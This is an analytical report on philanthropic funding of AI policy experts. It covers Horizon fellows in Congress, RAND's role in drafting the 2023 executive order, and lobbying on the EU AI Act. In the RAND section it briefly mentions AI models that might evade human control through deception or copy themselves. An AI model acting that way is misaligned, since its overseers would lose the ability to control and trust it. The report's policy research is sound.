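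The Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) lets universities, nonprofits and certain other organizations lend employees to federal agencies for a limited time under a written agreement. The employee usually stays on the lender's payroll, and the agency may or may not reimburse the lender.

Accounts differ on whether the law covers Congress. Politico and the Washington Examiner say it lets nonprofits pay fellows on Capitol Hill. Senator Cruz's 2024 letter cites the statute and describes only loans of staff to federal agencies, and Axios' *Scoop* likewise describes a program for executive branch officials. The claim that the law covers Congress is therefore doubtful, and a Senate fellow and a borrowed White House adviser may not work under the same rules.

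Ben Buchanan's case shows how easy it is to mistake who paid. Buchanan directed a project on cybersecurity and AI at CSET. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, held senior posts in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022 and brought Buchanan in under the IPA. *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (Washington Examiner, 2026) is based on records released under the Freedom of Information Act. The records show that Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and that the federal government reimbursed Georgetown at the end of each month.

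Georgetown paid Buchanan while he was a White House adviser, but taxpayers bore the cost. Georgetown's role and the $97 million that Open Philanthropy gave CSET between 2019 and 2021 could, on their own, wrongly suggest that Moskovitz was paying him. By contrast, Horizon uses donations to pay the salary of a fellow in a Senate office.

Reimbursement addresses the money but not the relationships. Buchanan's former boss hired him from CSET, a center that one donor had built, and he was on leave from a Georgetown professorship to which he could return. He told the Washington Examiner that he had "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff" and had followed every ethics rule. The Examiner itself concedes that ties to CSET don't show that the think tank or its donors dictated his opinions.

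It also stresses that Buchanan helped design limits on exports of advanced chips to China, which Anthropic later supported. But the letter it cites, in which Anthropic urged the government to keep the limits, dates from shortly after Trump took office in 2025. The limits already existed by then, so Anthropic's support is poor evidence that the company, or an investor in it, brought them about.

### Cruz's letters to four agencies

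On July 1, 2024, Senator Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to the Commerce Department, the Transportation Department, the Federal Trade Commission and the National Science Foundation (NSF) to ask who had done the work required by President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The order had given agencies more than 100 tasks, and the White House reported that they had met every 180-day deadline while hiring only 150 people for AI jobs. Cruz suspected that the agencies had used staff on loan.

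Cruz's letter to the NSF, released by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), asked for a list of everyone working there under the IPA and similar programs, with each person's title, office, duties and written agreement. He also asked how many people the agency had hired for AI work since October 2023, and how many existing employees it had moved onto AI. He gave the NSF two weeks to reply and said it had not yet responded to earlier inquiries from his staff.

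He had a good case on record-keeping. Agencies did not have to report these loans to the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency. As Axios noted, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found in 2022 that the personnel office therefore didn't know how often agencies used the program. The NSF's budget request included money for 1,630 IPA positions but did not disclose which organizations the staff came from or what they would work on. The auditors also saw advantages in the program.

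Cruz then went well beyond that evidence. He cited a *New York Post* report that Moskovitz was paying "his fellows" in AI roles at the National Security Council and the Defense and Commerce departments. In the next sentence, he concluded that "large AI technology companies are influencing the Biden administration's AI policy from the inside." The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin. Officials* described the payers as "Big Tech companies."

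To link Moskovitz's philanthropy to corporate influence, Cruz needed to show that Moskovitz was acting for a company, or that the fellows put the companies' wishes ahead of the administration's. His letter mentions officials who had previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but having worked for a company is different from being paid by it now. It also cites Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who had funded White House science staff.

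Complete answers from the agencies would have been the best test of the claim, because they would have shown which people were university scientists and which were fellows funded by philanthropists or companies. Cruz became the committee's chairman in January 2025. His office did not respond when the Washington Examiner sought comment for its 2026 article on Buchanan.

### The fellow and the chip bill

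Export controls on advanced chips are one area where researchers could trace a fellow's work toward a particular law. Many effective altruists support the controls because they worry about China developing AI for military use with few safeguards. National security conservatives support them too, so it is hard to tell whose argument persuaded a given senator.

The Washington Examiner reported that Horizon's profiles describe two fellows who worked on export controls. One, at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, did work "supporting export controls." The other, at the Commerce Department bureau that administers them, researched whether the controls could reduce combined risks from AI and biology. Both received offers to continue working in government.

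Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, also hosted a Horizon fellow. During the fellowship, his office worked with Senator Elizabeth Warren's on letters raising concerns about Nvidia's relationship with China. In August 2025, Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the most advanced chips. Senators then added it to their version of the annual defense bill. Banks's office did not respond when the paper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the act.

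The fellow might have proposed the bill, drafted it, checked its technical definitions or had nothing to do with it. The order of events is weak evidence of influence, because an office that already wants to legislate on chips has good reason to take on someone who understands them. The case for influence would be weaker if a draft predated the fellow's arrival, and much stronger if an email showed that the fellow suggested the idea first, though Banks might still have agreed for his own reasons.

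Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions and that the host office decides what each fellow does. A source close to the institute told the paper that some fellows are skeptical of export controls or of effective altruism. That source is anonymous, but anyone can check the essays the paper found, in which fellows criticized apocalyptic arguments about AI and overly burdensome regulation. TechCongress also supplies staff on the subject, and its *January 2025 Congressional Innovation Fellows* lists one fellow working on export controls for the Foreign Affairs Committee's majority.

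### Why Congress needs the help

Congress used to employ its own technology analysts. Its Office of Technology Assessment, set up in 1974, studied subjects from acid rain to the accuracy of polygraphs until Congress closed it in 1995 under Speaker Newt Gingrich. Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, calls the office a "resounding success" and wants Congress to rebuild it. He points out that the six largest technology companies now employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress, or roughly 350 in total.

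The shortage has persisted through three years of intense interest in AI. *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign...* (Irwin, October 2026) reported that no House member appeared to employ anyone who worked only on AI. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, was about to hire the first such person for the Congress that begins in January 2027. Cruz himself has said that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" with AI, according to *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a recommendation of the fellowship by the donor adviser Founders Pledge.

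The best argument for Horizon is that without its fellows, many offices would have had nobody to check what a company lobbyist told them. But this lack of expertise also gives the fellows more influence than they would have in a well-staffed office, because their colleagues may not know enough to disagree with them. That makes it more important who chose the fellows and why.

### Disclosure, recusal and public salaries

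Skaggs's remedy, full disclosure, would be easy to carry out. Agencies could report every loan of staff to the personnel office, including who bears the cost after reimbursement, and congressional offices could publish the same information about their fellows. The rule would have to require naming the original donor, since voters would learn almost nothing from a notice that "Vanguard Charitable" had paid for a fellow. Disclosure would have prevented much of the confusion about Buchanan. It would make less difference inside a Senate office, where colleagues probably know that a fellow comes from Horizon and rely on the fellow's advice anyway.

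Stretton's recusal proposal would go further. Taken literally, it would stop an AI fellow from working on AI whenever the funder had views about AI policy, which would end the fellowship in its present form. It would also keep a fellow sponsored by a health foundation from working on health bills. It would make more sense to keep fellows off bills that would make a major donor richer but let them work on bills the donor merely cares about. Even this narrower rule requires knowing who the donors are, which Horizon's use of donor-advised funds makes difficult.

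The most complete remedy is for the public to pay these salaries. The Washington Examiner counted nine Horizon fellows placed in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Paying all 15 for a year would cost about $2.2 million at the 2027 rate for an ordinary fellow, including the benefits stipend. Zwetsloot says he would welcome this. He told Politico that offices should ideally have their own permanent experts, in part so that corporate lobbyists don't overpower them, and that he hoped fellowships would one day be unnecessary.

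Public salaries would end the reliance on donors but wouldn't make the experts neutral. The people best qualified for the jobs might well be former Horizon fellows, and a new assessment office would be as exposed to a hostile majority as the old one was in 1995. Congress would at least control the hiring and could decide how many of its experts work on catastrophic risk and how many on discrimination or fraud. Until Congress pays for them, the most useful rule is disclosure of the original donor, and recusal should be kept for direct financial conflicts.

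### The six questions applied to the fellowships

The critics' strongest evidence of control concerns who was selected more than what they concluded. Open Philanthropy preferred applicants who shared its priorities in both the first and second rounds of fellowships. Neither Politico nor the Washington Examiner reported a case of the funder or Horizon telling a fellow what to advise. Some fellows published dissenting essays, which is evidence against the idea that they had to conform.

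The first grant to Horizon was public, but the sources of more than half of its later money are not. Opponents also have little chance to contest a fellow's advice, because most of it stays inside the office. The same would be true of an aide on a public salary, so this is more a weakness of congressional staffing than a fault of this funder.

There is still no proof that the placements affected policy. For either licensing or the GAIN AI Act, critics would need to show what each senator planned before the fellow arrived, and nobody outside the two offices seems to know. A list of placements also cannot settle whether other concerns lost out, which requires comparing what Congress did on each subject, or whether Moskovitz stood to profit, which requires a record of what he owned and when.

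## Think-tank grants and the 2023 executive order on AI

Think tanks publish reports and testify before Congress, so their advice is easier to trace than that of fellows, which mostly stays inside the offices where they work. The RAND Corporation, a nonprofit think tank that has studied American security and domestic policy for about 75 years, helped draft President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. It received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. Readers can compare what a RAND researcher publicly asked for in September 2023 with the order Biden signed six weeks later.

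### The grants

CSET, the Georgetown think tank where Zwetsloot and Buchanan worked, started in January 2019 with $55 million over five years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support* lists another $8 million from January 2021, and *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* lists $38.92 million over three years. News reports usually put the total at $97 million and the last grant at $42 million, a figure that also appeared in an article on CSET's website. The three listed grants total almost $102 million, which fits CSET's statement that its funding had passed $100 million.

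Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, became RAND's chief executive in 2022. Open Philanthropy soon began giving to RAND and let Matheny decide how to spend every gift in the table below. The figures come from Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*, its 2024 and 2025 successors, and pages published by Open Philanthropy.

| Date | Amount | Use |
|---|---|---|
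| April 2023 | $5.5 million | A technology policy training program and a research fund |
| May 2023 | $10 million or $14 million | Biosecurity research and training |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | Training, RAND's graduate school, a China research center and a research fund |
| April 2024 | $2.5 million | Training and a research fund |
| After July 2024 | $6 million | RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center |
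| May 2025 | $2.5 million | The same four uses as in October 2023 |

Politico reported the May 2023 gift as $10 million, but Open Philanthropy lists a $14 million biosecurity gift that is probably the same one, so the gifts total between $37 million and $41 million, not counting another in July 2024. The 2023 gifts alone total at least $26 million. Most accounts repeat a figure of "over $15 million" because they leave out the October gift.

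The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, also received several grants to study the dangers of advanced AI. One, in 2020, went to the researcher Paul Scharre, who later argued for licensing advanced AI, according to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. A CNAS spokesperson said the think tank takes no institutional positions on policy.

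### How much control each kind of grant allows

A funder can exert control when it chooses what to pay for, while the work is under way, and when it decides whether to pay again.

A project grant sets the research topic in advance. In 2019 the Hewlett Foundation, another large donor, gave CSET $2 million over 24 months for its CyberAI program. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* lists four initial topics for the program, including the use of AI in cyberattacks and cyberdefense. Buchanan ran that program, so Moskovitz was not the only donor behind his work at CSET. The CNAS grant for Scharre was narrower because it also specified who would do the research.

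General support leaves the choice of topics to the think tank, so it normally gives the donor less control. CSET's spokesperson said the center had "complete and independent discretion" over its research and recommendations. But nearly all of CSET's money came from Open Philanthropy, and a center may worry about displeasing a donor that could close it by withdrawing support. Grants lasting three or five years delay that worry until renewal.

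With a discretionary gift, the funder chooses a person and lets that person choose the work. Once the money reached RAND, Open Philanthropy had less say over it than Hewlett had over the CyberAI grant. Open Philanthropy gave largely because Matheny's earlier work had impressed it, and it knew his priorities well. The money also gave him power inside RAND, since he could start a program without persuading a government client to pay for it. The gifts came every few months, so Open Philanthropy had regular chances to stop if it disliked the results.

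Jeffrey Hiday, a RAND spokesperson, told Politico that RAND has "strict guidelines that prevent any funder from influencing our analysis or outcomes." Guidelines like these can stop a donor from rewriting a report, but they are little help if the donor already trusts the chief executive's judgment and doesn't want to change anything.

### Alstott's licensing plan and his testimony

Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, had worked with Matheny in the Biden White House. In April 2023, the month of Open Philanthropy's first gift to RAND, he was circulating a detailed plan for licensing AI. On April 19 he emailed it to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organizations founded by the eBay billionaire Pierre Omidyar. He wrote that about 40 congressional staffers from both parties had already received it. He stressed that it was "not a RAND report" and asked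 the recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet.

Hiday confirmed the email and said Alstott wanted the plan kept private because it wasn't final. That is plausible, since people in Washington often circulate drafts. But 40 staff members could absorb the argument before anyone who disagreed could answer it. The email is weaker evidence that the donor's money shaped the plan. Alstott had a detailed proposal ready by the middle of the month in which the donor made the gift, so he had probably formed his views earlier. Hiday said the grants had no bearing on RAND's recommendations.

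Alstott made his case in public on September 19, before a Senate subcommittee on emerging threats. The U.S. Senate's *Advanced Technology* (2023) lists two other witnesses, Gregory Allen and Dewey Murdick, CSET's executive director. At least two of the three worked for think tanks that Open Philanthropy funded. Alstott warned that without safeguards, AI would eventually let one person cause a pandemic that killed millions. Senator Mitt Romney, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said the testimony "underscored the fright that exists in my soul."

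In his written testimony, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Alstott (2023) made six recommendations to the government and noted that the opinions were his own. A footnote describes RAND's policy of disclosing who pays for its published research, then adds that testimony is not a research publication. He did not mention Open Philanthropy, so although the grants were on its website, a senator would have had to know to look there.

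### RAND's part in the drafting

At a RAND staff meeting in October 2023, one employee worried that the connection with Open Philanthropy might damage RAND's reputation for rigor and objectivity, according to CryptoRank's summary of Politico's reporting. This suggests that criticism of the funding wasn't confined to RAND's political opponents, but one employee's concern, reported second-hand, is not evidence that anyone altered research.

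Biden signed the order on October 30. In December, Politico reported that Alstott and other RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, and that they had worked mainly on Section 4, which deals with safety and security. Senator Cruz repeated those findings in a September 2024 letter to Matheny, released by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). Cruz added that, a few days before Biden signed, Matheny had "openly admitted" that RAND helped with the drafting.

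RAND doesn't deny that it helped with the order. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) reports that Hiday told Politico that RAND exists to do research and share it with policymakers. According to Cruz's letter, a spokesperson described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. Two years later, in Fox News's *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force against Trump's AI*, a spokesperson said that Matheny himself had "no role" in crafting the order and that RAND's researchers had given technical expertise "in response to requests from policymakers."

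According to Liberty Nation, an AI researcher quoted by Politico had no objection to RAND helping the administration "draft and implement its own priorities," but thought RAND had become an "influence operation" by acting as "the initial recommender for key provisions." So it matters a good deal whether officials had already decided to make companies report on their most powerful models and asked RAND how to word the rule, or whether RAND suggested the rule. RAND's two accounts don't settle this. "Initial recommendations" suggests that the ideas came from RAND, and "in response to requests" suggests that officials asked for advice. Both would be true if an official had asked RAND an open question, such as what to do about AI and bioweapons.

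Alstott and Matheny might also have had this access without a grant. Both had come to RAND from White House posts in science and national security, according to VentureBeat. Officials drafting the order could therefore have called them as former colleagues. Open Philanthropy's money could pay for research and staff, but it did not create those relationships.

### Are all six recommendations in the order?

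Cruz wrote that the order "captures all six of the policy recommendations" in Alstott's testimony. In his footnote, he tells readers to compare the two documents but quotes neither. The table below compares them, using the order as printed in the Federal Register, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

| Alstott's recommendation | Section 4 of the order | Match |
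|---|---|---|
| 1. Owners of very large computing clusters must report them, secure them and check who is using them for very large computations | Owners must report each cluster's location and power. Planned identity checks cover only foreign customers of cloud companies. No security standard for clusters | Partial |
| 2. Developers must protect their most powerful models from theft, perhaps starting at 10²⁶ training operations | Developers above 10²⁶ operations must report what protection they use. No minimum standard | Partial, with the same number |
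| 3. Independent assessors must check models before, during and after training, and unsafe models could be held back | Developers must report the results of their safety tests. No independent assessor and no power to stop a release | Weak |
| 4. Companies and agencies get a legal safe harbor for sharing safety problems | No safe harbor | None |
| 5. Companies that sell made-to-order DNA, or machines that make it, must check their customers | A framework to encourage customer checks. Federally funded researchers must buy from suppliers that follow it | Close, but weaker |
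| 6. DNA suppliers must screen orders above a certain length, such as 50 base pairs, for dangerous sequences | The same framework covers screening, with technical standards and stress tests. No minimum length | Close, but weaker |

The two documents cover much of the same ground, as Cruz said, but "all six" is an overstatement. Section 4 has no equivalent of the safe harbor, and it omits the most important part of the third recommendation. Alstott compared independent assessment to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches, and suggested holding a model back until its developer had fixed the problems. That is close to licensing, the policy Raji and other critics most feared. Under Section 4, a company could report an alarming test result to the government and release the model the next day.

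The omission may reflect the limits of presidential power more than officials' view of Alstott's advice. The order relied on the Defense Production Act to demand information from companies, but a full licensing system would probably have needed a new law. Section 4 still told the Department of Homeland Security to recommend ways to regulate models that could help someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

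The number 10²⁶ is the best textual evidence that RAND influenced the order. Alstott described it as several times more computation than anyone had used to train an AI system. An official who wanted to cover the next generation of models but spare existing ones might have chosen the same round number independently, though a shared source seems more likely. The order's threshold for computing clusters, however, was not copied from his testimony. Alstott suggested 10,000 advanced chips, but the order set the line at 10²⁰ operations a second, which would have required around 100,000 leading 2023 AI chips at roughly 10¹⁵ each.

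Some of the ideas are also older than Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND. The plan to identify foreign cloud customers built on Executive Order 13984, which Trump issued on January 19, 2021, the last full day of his first term. Biden's order reused several of its definitions. Under Biden's order, officials were to draw on existing government guidance for DNA screening. In July 2023, two months before Alstott testified, seven AI companies promised the White House that they would test their models before release, share information about risks and protect unreleased models from theft.

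Section 4 also contains ideas that are not on Alstott's list and are more distinctive of people worried about catastrophe. It covers models that could evade human control "through means of deception or obfuscation," and companies had to report tests of whether a model could copy itself. A critic looking for the influence of the catastrophic-risk movement would do better to ask who proposed those clauses than who proposed DNA screening, which has supporters who have never thought about runaway AI.

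Even a perfect match between the testimony and the order would not show who influenced whom. The order came only 41 days after the testimony and fills 36 pages of the *Federal Register*, so officials must have begun drafting it before Alstott spoke. If RAND had already sent its drafts, he may have been telling senators what he had earlier told the White House. He could also have been recommending things he knew the administration already planned. Comparing an outline from before RAND's involvement with RAND's drafts and the final text would provide far better evidence than the testimony.

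Cruz asked for something close to this. He wanted RAND to explain its part in the drafting in detail, name everyone there who had advised the government on the order, and identify which staff had received pay from another organization. But he spent much of the letter accusing RAND of helping the administration censor social media, and he called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies," meaning firms such as Anthropic and OpenAI. That is wrong, because Open Philanthropy's money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna. His point that Matheny also sat on Horizon's board was better, since it connected two supposedly separate grantees.

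### The House Science Committee's objections

The order gave a large role to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency, which was to house a new AI Safety Institute. On November 2, 2023, three days after Biden signed the order, NIST staff told the House Science Committee that they intended to fund AI safety research at two outside groups. NIST had not held a competition or published a notice. It then did not mention the plan at a public meeting on November 17 or a congressional briefing on December 11.

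Six members of the committee, including its Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, wrote to NIST on December 14. They did not name the groups. Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* identified one group as RAND, citing an AI researcher and someone who worked on policy at a major technology company, both with knowledge of the plan. The company may have had its own reasons to want RAND kept out.

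Much of the letter was about the quality of the science. The lawmakers complained that outside groups working on AI safety often "hide behind secrecy" and offer no evidence for their claims. In a footnote, they cited a RAND report on AI and biological weapons as an example of work that had not gone through academic peer review. They also pointed to "significant disagreement" among experts about how to define or measure safety problems, according to a WIRED article reposted by AIPressRoom.

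These objections would have been just as reasonable if RAND had never taken money from Moskovitz. RAND says it puts its research through a demanding internal quality review, but outsiders can't easily judge a review they don't see. Disagreement about measurement is a reason to distrust confident claims about AI risk, but it is also a reason for a measurement agency to fund more research.

NIST replied that it was "exploring options for a competitive process" and that "no determinations have been made." It would not say what its staff had told the committee on November 2. On December 19 it asked the public for advice on standards for testing AI models, possibly because of the letter. Congress had learned of a noncompetitive grant and challenged it while NIST could still change course. That is harder to do with advice given privately to the White House.

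### The policies after January 2025

Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office and less than 15 months after Biden signed it. According to Fortune (2025), his administration said the order had placed "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" on companies and threatened American leadership. The administration kept the AI Safety Institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

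The administration then changed direction in the spring of 2026, when the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to find and exploit software flaws alarmed officials. By May, the renamed center had agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release and had completed more than 40 evaluations (Goldman, 2026, *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*). Kevin Hassett, a senior White House economic adviser, said companies should release such models only after "they've been proven safe — just like an FDA drug."

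On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order inviting companies to give the government 30 days to examine new models before sharing them with other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that some of the order's tasks resemble those in Biden's, but that the process is voluntary and the emphasis has moved from safety toward security, particularly against cyberattacks. Later that month, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic, which led to the takedown of two of its models. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described the controls as "effectively creating a licensing regime."

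So RAND's influence through the 2023 order was not very durable in law, because the next president can quickly cancel an executive order. The testing center outlasted the order's reporting rules.

The reversal also weakens the argument that only donor money could have put such policies on the agenda. Trump officials regarded effective altruists as opponents, yet they turned to testing before release and, with Anthropic, went further than Biden had. They seem to have changed their minds because of a model's hacking ability. RAND's defenders can fairly say that its researchers saw the need early. A critic can reply that the 2023 order left behind a testing center and ready-made ideas, which made those responses easier to adopt. Both may be right, but neither point settles whether RAND's private role in 2023 was proper, because a sensible policy can still be made in a way that excludes the public.

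### What the RAND case answers among the six questions

The evidence that the grants affected policy is stronger than any such evidence for the fellowships. RAND supplied written text, and officials probably used some of it. Nobody has shown which requirements Biden would have left out without RAND's text, and the final order was much weaker than Alstott wanted.

The funder chose Matheny and left him to choose the work. No one has produced an instruction about what RAND should conclude, and its researchers disagree in public. One of them wrote in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that pandemics and nuclear war were more tangible concerns than AI doom. At a panel that RAND publicized in March 2024, one researcher named inequality as his main worry about AI, and another feared a slow loss of human agency. These differences are evidence against a party line across RAND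 as a whole, but they are less informative about the technology and security center, which Alstott directed and which received $6 million of the gifts.

Open Philanthropy published its grants, but Alstott kept his licensing plan private, and the public learned the extent of RAND's drafting from a reporter about six weeks after Biden signed the order. Opponents of the reporting rules therefore couldn't respond to RAND's drafts while officials were still deciding what to keep. The public comment process for agency rules doesn't apply to executive orders, but the White House could still have published the outside drafts and named the people who wrote them and the donors who paid for their work.

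## Funded experts and AI lawmaking in Brussels and London

The European Union published successive versions of its AI Act over three years, whereas the public first saw Biden's AI order when it was finished, so anyone can compare what lobbyists asked for in the Act with what they got. Open Philanthropy's own money is hard to find in Brussels during those years. In London, people and groups it funded had closer links to the government, but Britain passed no AI law for them to influence.

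### Who paid for catastrophic-risk work in Brussels

Open Philanthropy's clearest investment in EU policy is a fellowship, but the money earmarked for it came too late to affect the Act, which negotiators settled in December 2023. Open Philanthropy recommended $662,378 for the Talos Network, which prepares people for careers in European AI policy. Good Ventures dates that grant to July 2024 and lists another $1,493,840 after it. Good Ventures' *Training for Good — Operating Costs and EU Tech Policy Fellowship* (2025) adds $461,069. Training for Good is Talos's former name, so the three amounts, about $2.6 million in total, went to one organization.

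Talos resembles Horizon, its American counterpart, but mostly takes people early in their careers. Conrad's *Talos Network needs your support in 2025* describes 40 to 50 fellows a year who train for eight weeks, spend seven days meeting policymakers in Brussels and can then take a placement of four to six months.

While lawmakers were still writing the Act, other effective altruist donors paid for the program. Longterm Wiki's *8-month programme helping ambitious graduates to launch EU policy careers* lists $114,000 from the EA Infrastructure Fund in 2022, and another $69,000 that July for about ten trainees. It also lists $999,000 in September 2023 for Training for Good's operating costs and a journalism fellowship. That grant's title follows Open Philanthropy's usual form, so Open Philanthropy probably made the grant, and some of the money may have helped fund the European program during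 the last months of negotiation.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American nonprofit that campaigns against threats to human survival, was far more visible in Brussels. Its backers were Elon Musk, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin, according to a NEWS.am summary of a Politico article from late 2022. FLI had three people working on EU policy. It also runs a website about the Act, and the site's newsletter has more than 40,000 subscribers, according to *The AI Act* (Uuk, 2021). The site names FLI as its publisher, though a reader who is only looking up an article of the Act may not notice.

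FLI also helped fund The Future Society, a nonprofit that lobbied on the Act. LobbyFacts' *The Future Society* (2024) reproduces the group's entry in the EU's lobbying register, which lists a 2023 budget of just under €2 million, including €365,000 from FLI. The largest contributor was a company, DALHAP Investments, which gave €750,000. Open Philanthropy is not listed, but €377,000 came through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which has also passed money to Horizon without naming the original donor.

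According to Politico's 2022 article, FLI had influenced some of the most disputed parts of the Act, often at the expense of Google and Microsoft. Some people worried that FLI would draw attention to unlikely threats. Mark Brakel, FLI's European policy director, replied that AI safety failures were already happening, citing planes that crashed because pilots couldn't overrule the autopilot. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the center-right lawmaker Axel Voss, thought FLI was "sometimes a bit too worried about technology" but found it pragmatic and technically competent.

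AlgorithmWatch, a European group that studies AI's present effects, complains that effective altruism and longtermism receive "outsized resources." Its side of the debate also has donors. The European AI & Society Fund's *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI* announces money for groups that campaign against discrimination and biometric surveillance, among other things.

### How general-purpose models got into the Act

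In April 2021 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, published a draft AI Act that regulated AI systems according to their use. The draft set strict rules for programs that rank job applicants and almost none for spam filters. It didn't cover general-purpose models, such as those that later powered ChatGPT, because they have no single use. A small company that built a hiring tool on OpenAI's model would have had to comply with the Act, but OpenAI would not have.

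Within months, FLI objected in its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (August 2021), which pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-3 often produced sentences linking Muslims with violence. Slovenia, which was then chairing negotiations between national governments in the Council, added an article on general-purpose AI. In 2022 the next chair, France, proposed duties for developers, who would check their own compliance.

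FLI asked for more in *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), which proposed that developers assess foreseeable misuse, register their systems and have an outside body check them before sale. A month later, *The EU AI law will not be future-proof* (Shrishak and Uuk, 2022), by a researcher at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties and one from FLI, argued that the Act should cover general-purpose AI systems.

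Google and Microsoft took the opposite side. A Google vice president said in April 2022 that general-purpose models should not have to meet the high-risk rules, DataEthics.eu reports. Microsoft told the Czech government, the Council's next chair, that the Act did not need a section on these models. At the end of 2022, the Council decided to apply some of the high-risk rules to general-purpose AI but left the Commission to work out how. This gave the companies more time, although FLI had got these systems into the Act. Public letters and position papers show what each side wanted, but Competition Policy International's *Big Tech Calls On EU Not To Regulate General Purpose Artificial Intelligence* notes that no data exist on lobbyists' meetings with the Council.

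ChatGPT then made the question urgent. In March 2023, the two members of the European Parliament (MEPs) leading its work on the Act, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed treating systems that write complex text without human oversight as high-risk. In April, the AI Now Institute and other critics of AI's present harms, including the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, argued that the Act must cover general-purpose AI. Gebru has called effective altruists' approach to AI safety dangerous, but she and FLI wanted much the same thing on this point.

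Parliament chose a middle course in June. Developers of "foundation models," its term for large models that others can adapt, would have to address foreseeable risks to health, safety, rights, the environment and democracy. They would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. But Parliament did not automatically classify the models as high-risk.

### What the companies asked for

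Much of the evidence about company lobbying comes from Corporate Europe Observatory, which describes itself as a "research and campaign group" opposed to corporate influence over EU policy (Schyns 2023, *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine*). It thinks lawmakers should keep big technology companies at a distance, as they do tobacco companies. Its *Byte by byte* (2023) calls for more openness about lobbying but does not name the group's own funders. The company documents the group obtained through freedom of information requests are better evidence than its conclusions about motive.

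In those papers, Google wanted rules only for the most capable models, and only when someone deployed them for high-risk uses. Microsoft wanted to remove references to independent experts. Google, Microsoft and Meta all opposed the copyright summary. Meta sent governments a 134-page table of the competing drafts with a column for its own wording. OpenAI asked MEPs for "flexibility." Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave Europe if it couldn't comply, then withdrew the threat.

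Companies also had far more meetings. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings on AI between senior Commission officials and outsiders in 2023. Of these, 84 were with industry and trade associations, 12 with civil society and one with academics. Google alone had ten. MEPs reported 277 meetings on AI, two-thirds of them with industry. The MEP count is less reliable because only slightly over half of MEPs log meetings in a way that researchers can match consistently with the lobbying register (Transparency International EU, 2026). Meeting counts also don't show who persuaded whom. Still, digital companies and their associations spent €113 million on EU lobbying on all subjects in 2023, and €151 million in 2025 (Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025)). The Future Society's entire 2023 budget was less than 2 percent of what they spent that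 year.

Small organizations could still get meetings with officials. The Future Society, which declared the equivalent of two full-time lobbyists, met Commissioners' staff about the Act on October 6, November 23 and November 30, 2023. The last two meetings took place when the duties on general-purpose models were in danger.

France, Germany and Italy had begun to oppose binding rules for these models that autumn. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who was advising the start-up Mistral, argued that the proposed rules would in effect prohibit European language models. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* (2023) connects him and Mistral to France's position. The evidence about Aleph Alpha, a German start-up, is weaker. Germany supported France and had a motive in its hope of building its own AI industry, but that doesn't show what Aleph Alpha requested.

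### What the final Act contained

Negotiators reached a deal on the EU AI Act on December 8, 2023, after a 36-hour session (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024, *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*). The Act puts basic duties on developers of general-purpose models and heavier ones on developers of models with "systemic risk." It presumes such risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. Developers of systemic-risk models have to evaluate them, including by trying to provoke bad behavior, and reduce the risks they find (Fortune, 2025). The table compares the Act with some of the main demands, including those FLI made in July 2023 (Brakel and Uuk, 2023, *FLI Position Paper*).

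| Demand | Who made it | In the final Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Binding duties on general-purpose models | FLI, AI Now Institute and others | Yes |
| A check by an outside body before sale | FLI | No, developers evaluate their own models |
| Developers must check who their customers are | FLI | No |
| A new EU agency | FLI | Partly, as an AI Office inside the Commission |
| Rules for only the most capable models | Microsoft | Partly, since they carry heavier duties |
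| No summary of copyrighted training material | Google, Microsoft, Meta | No, developers must publish a summary of training content |
| No binding rules for the models | France, Germany, Italy | No |

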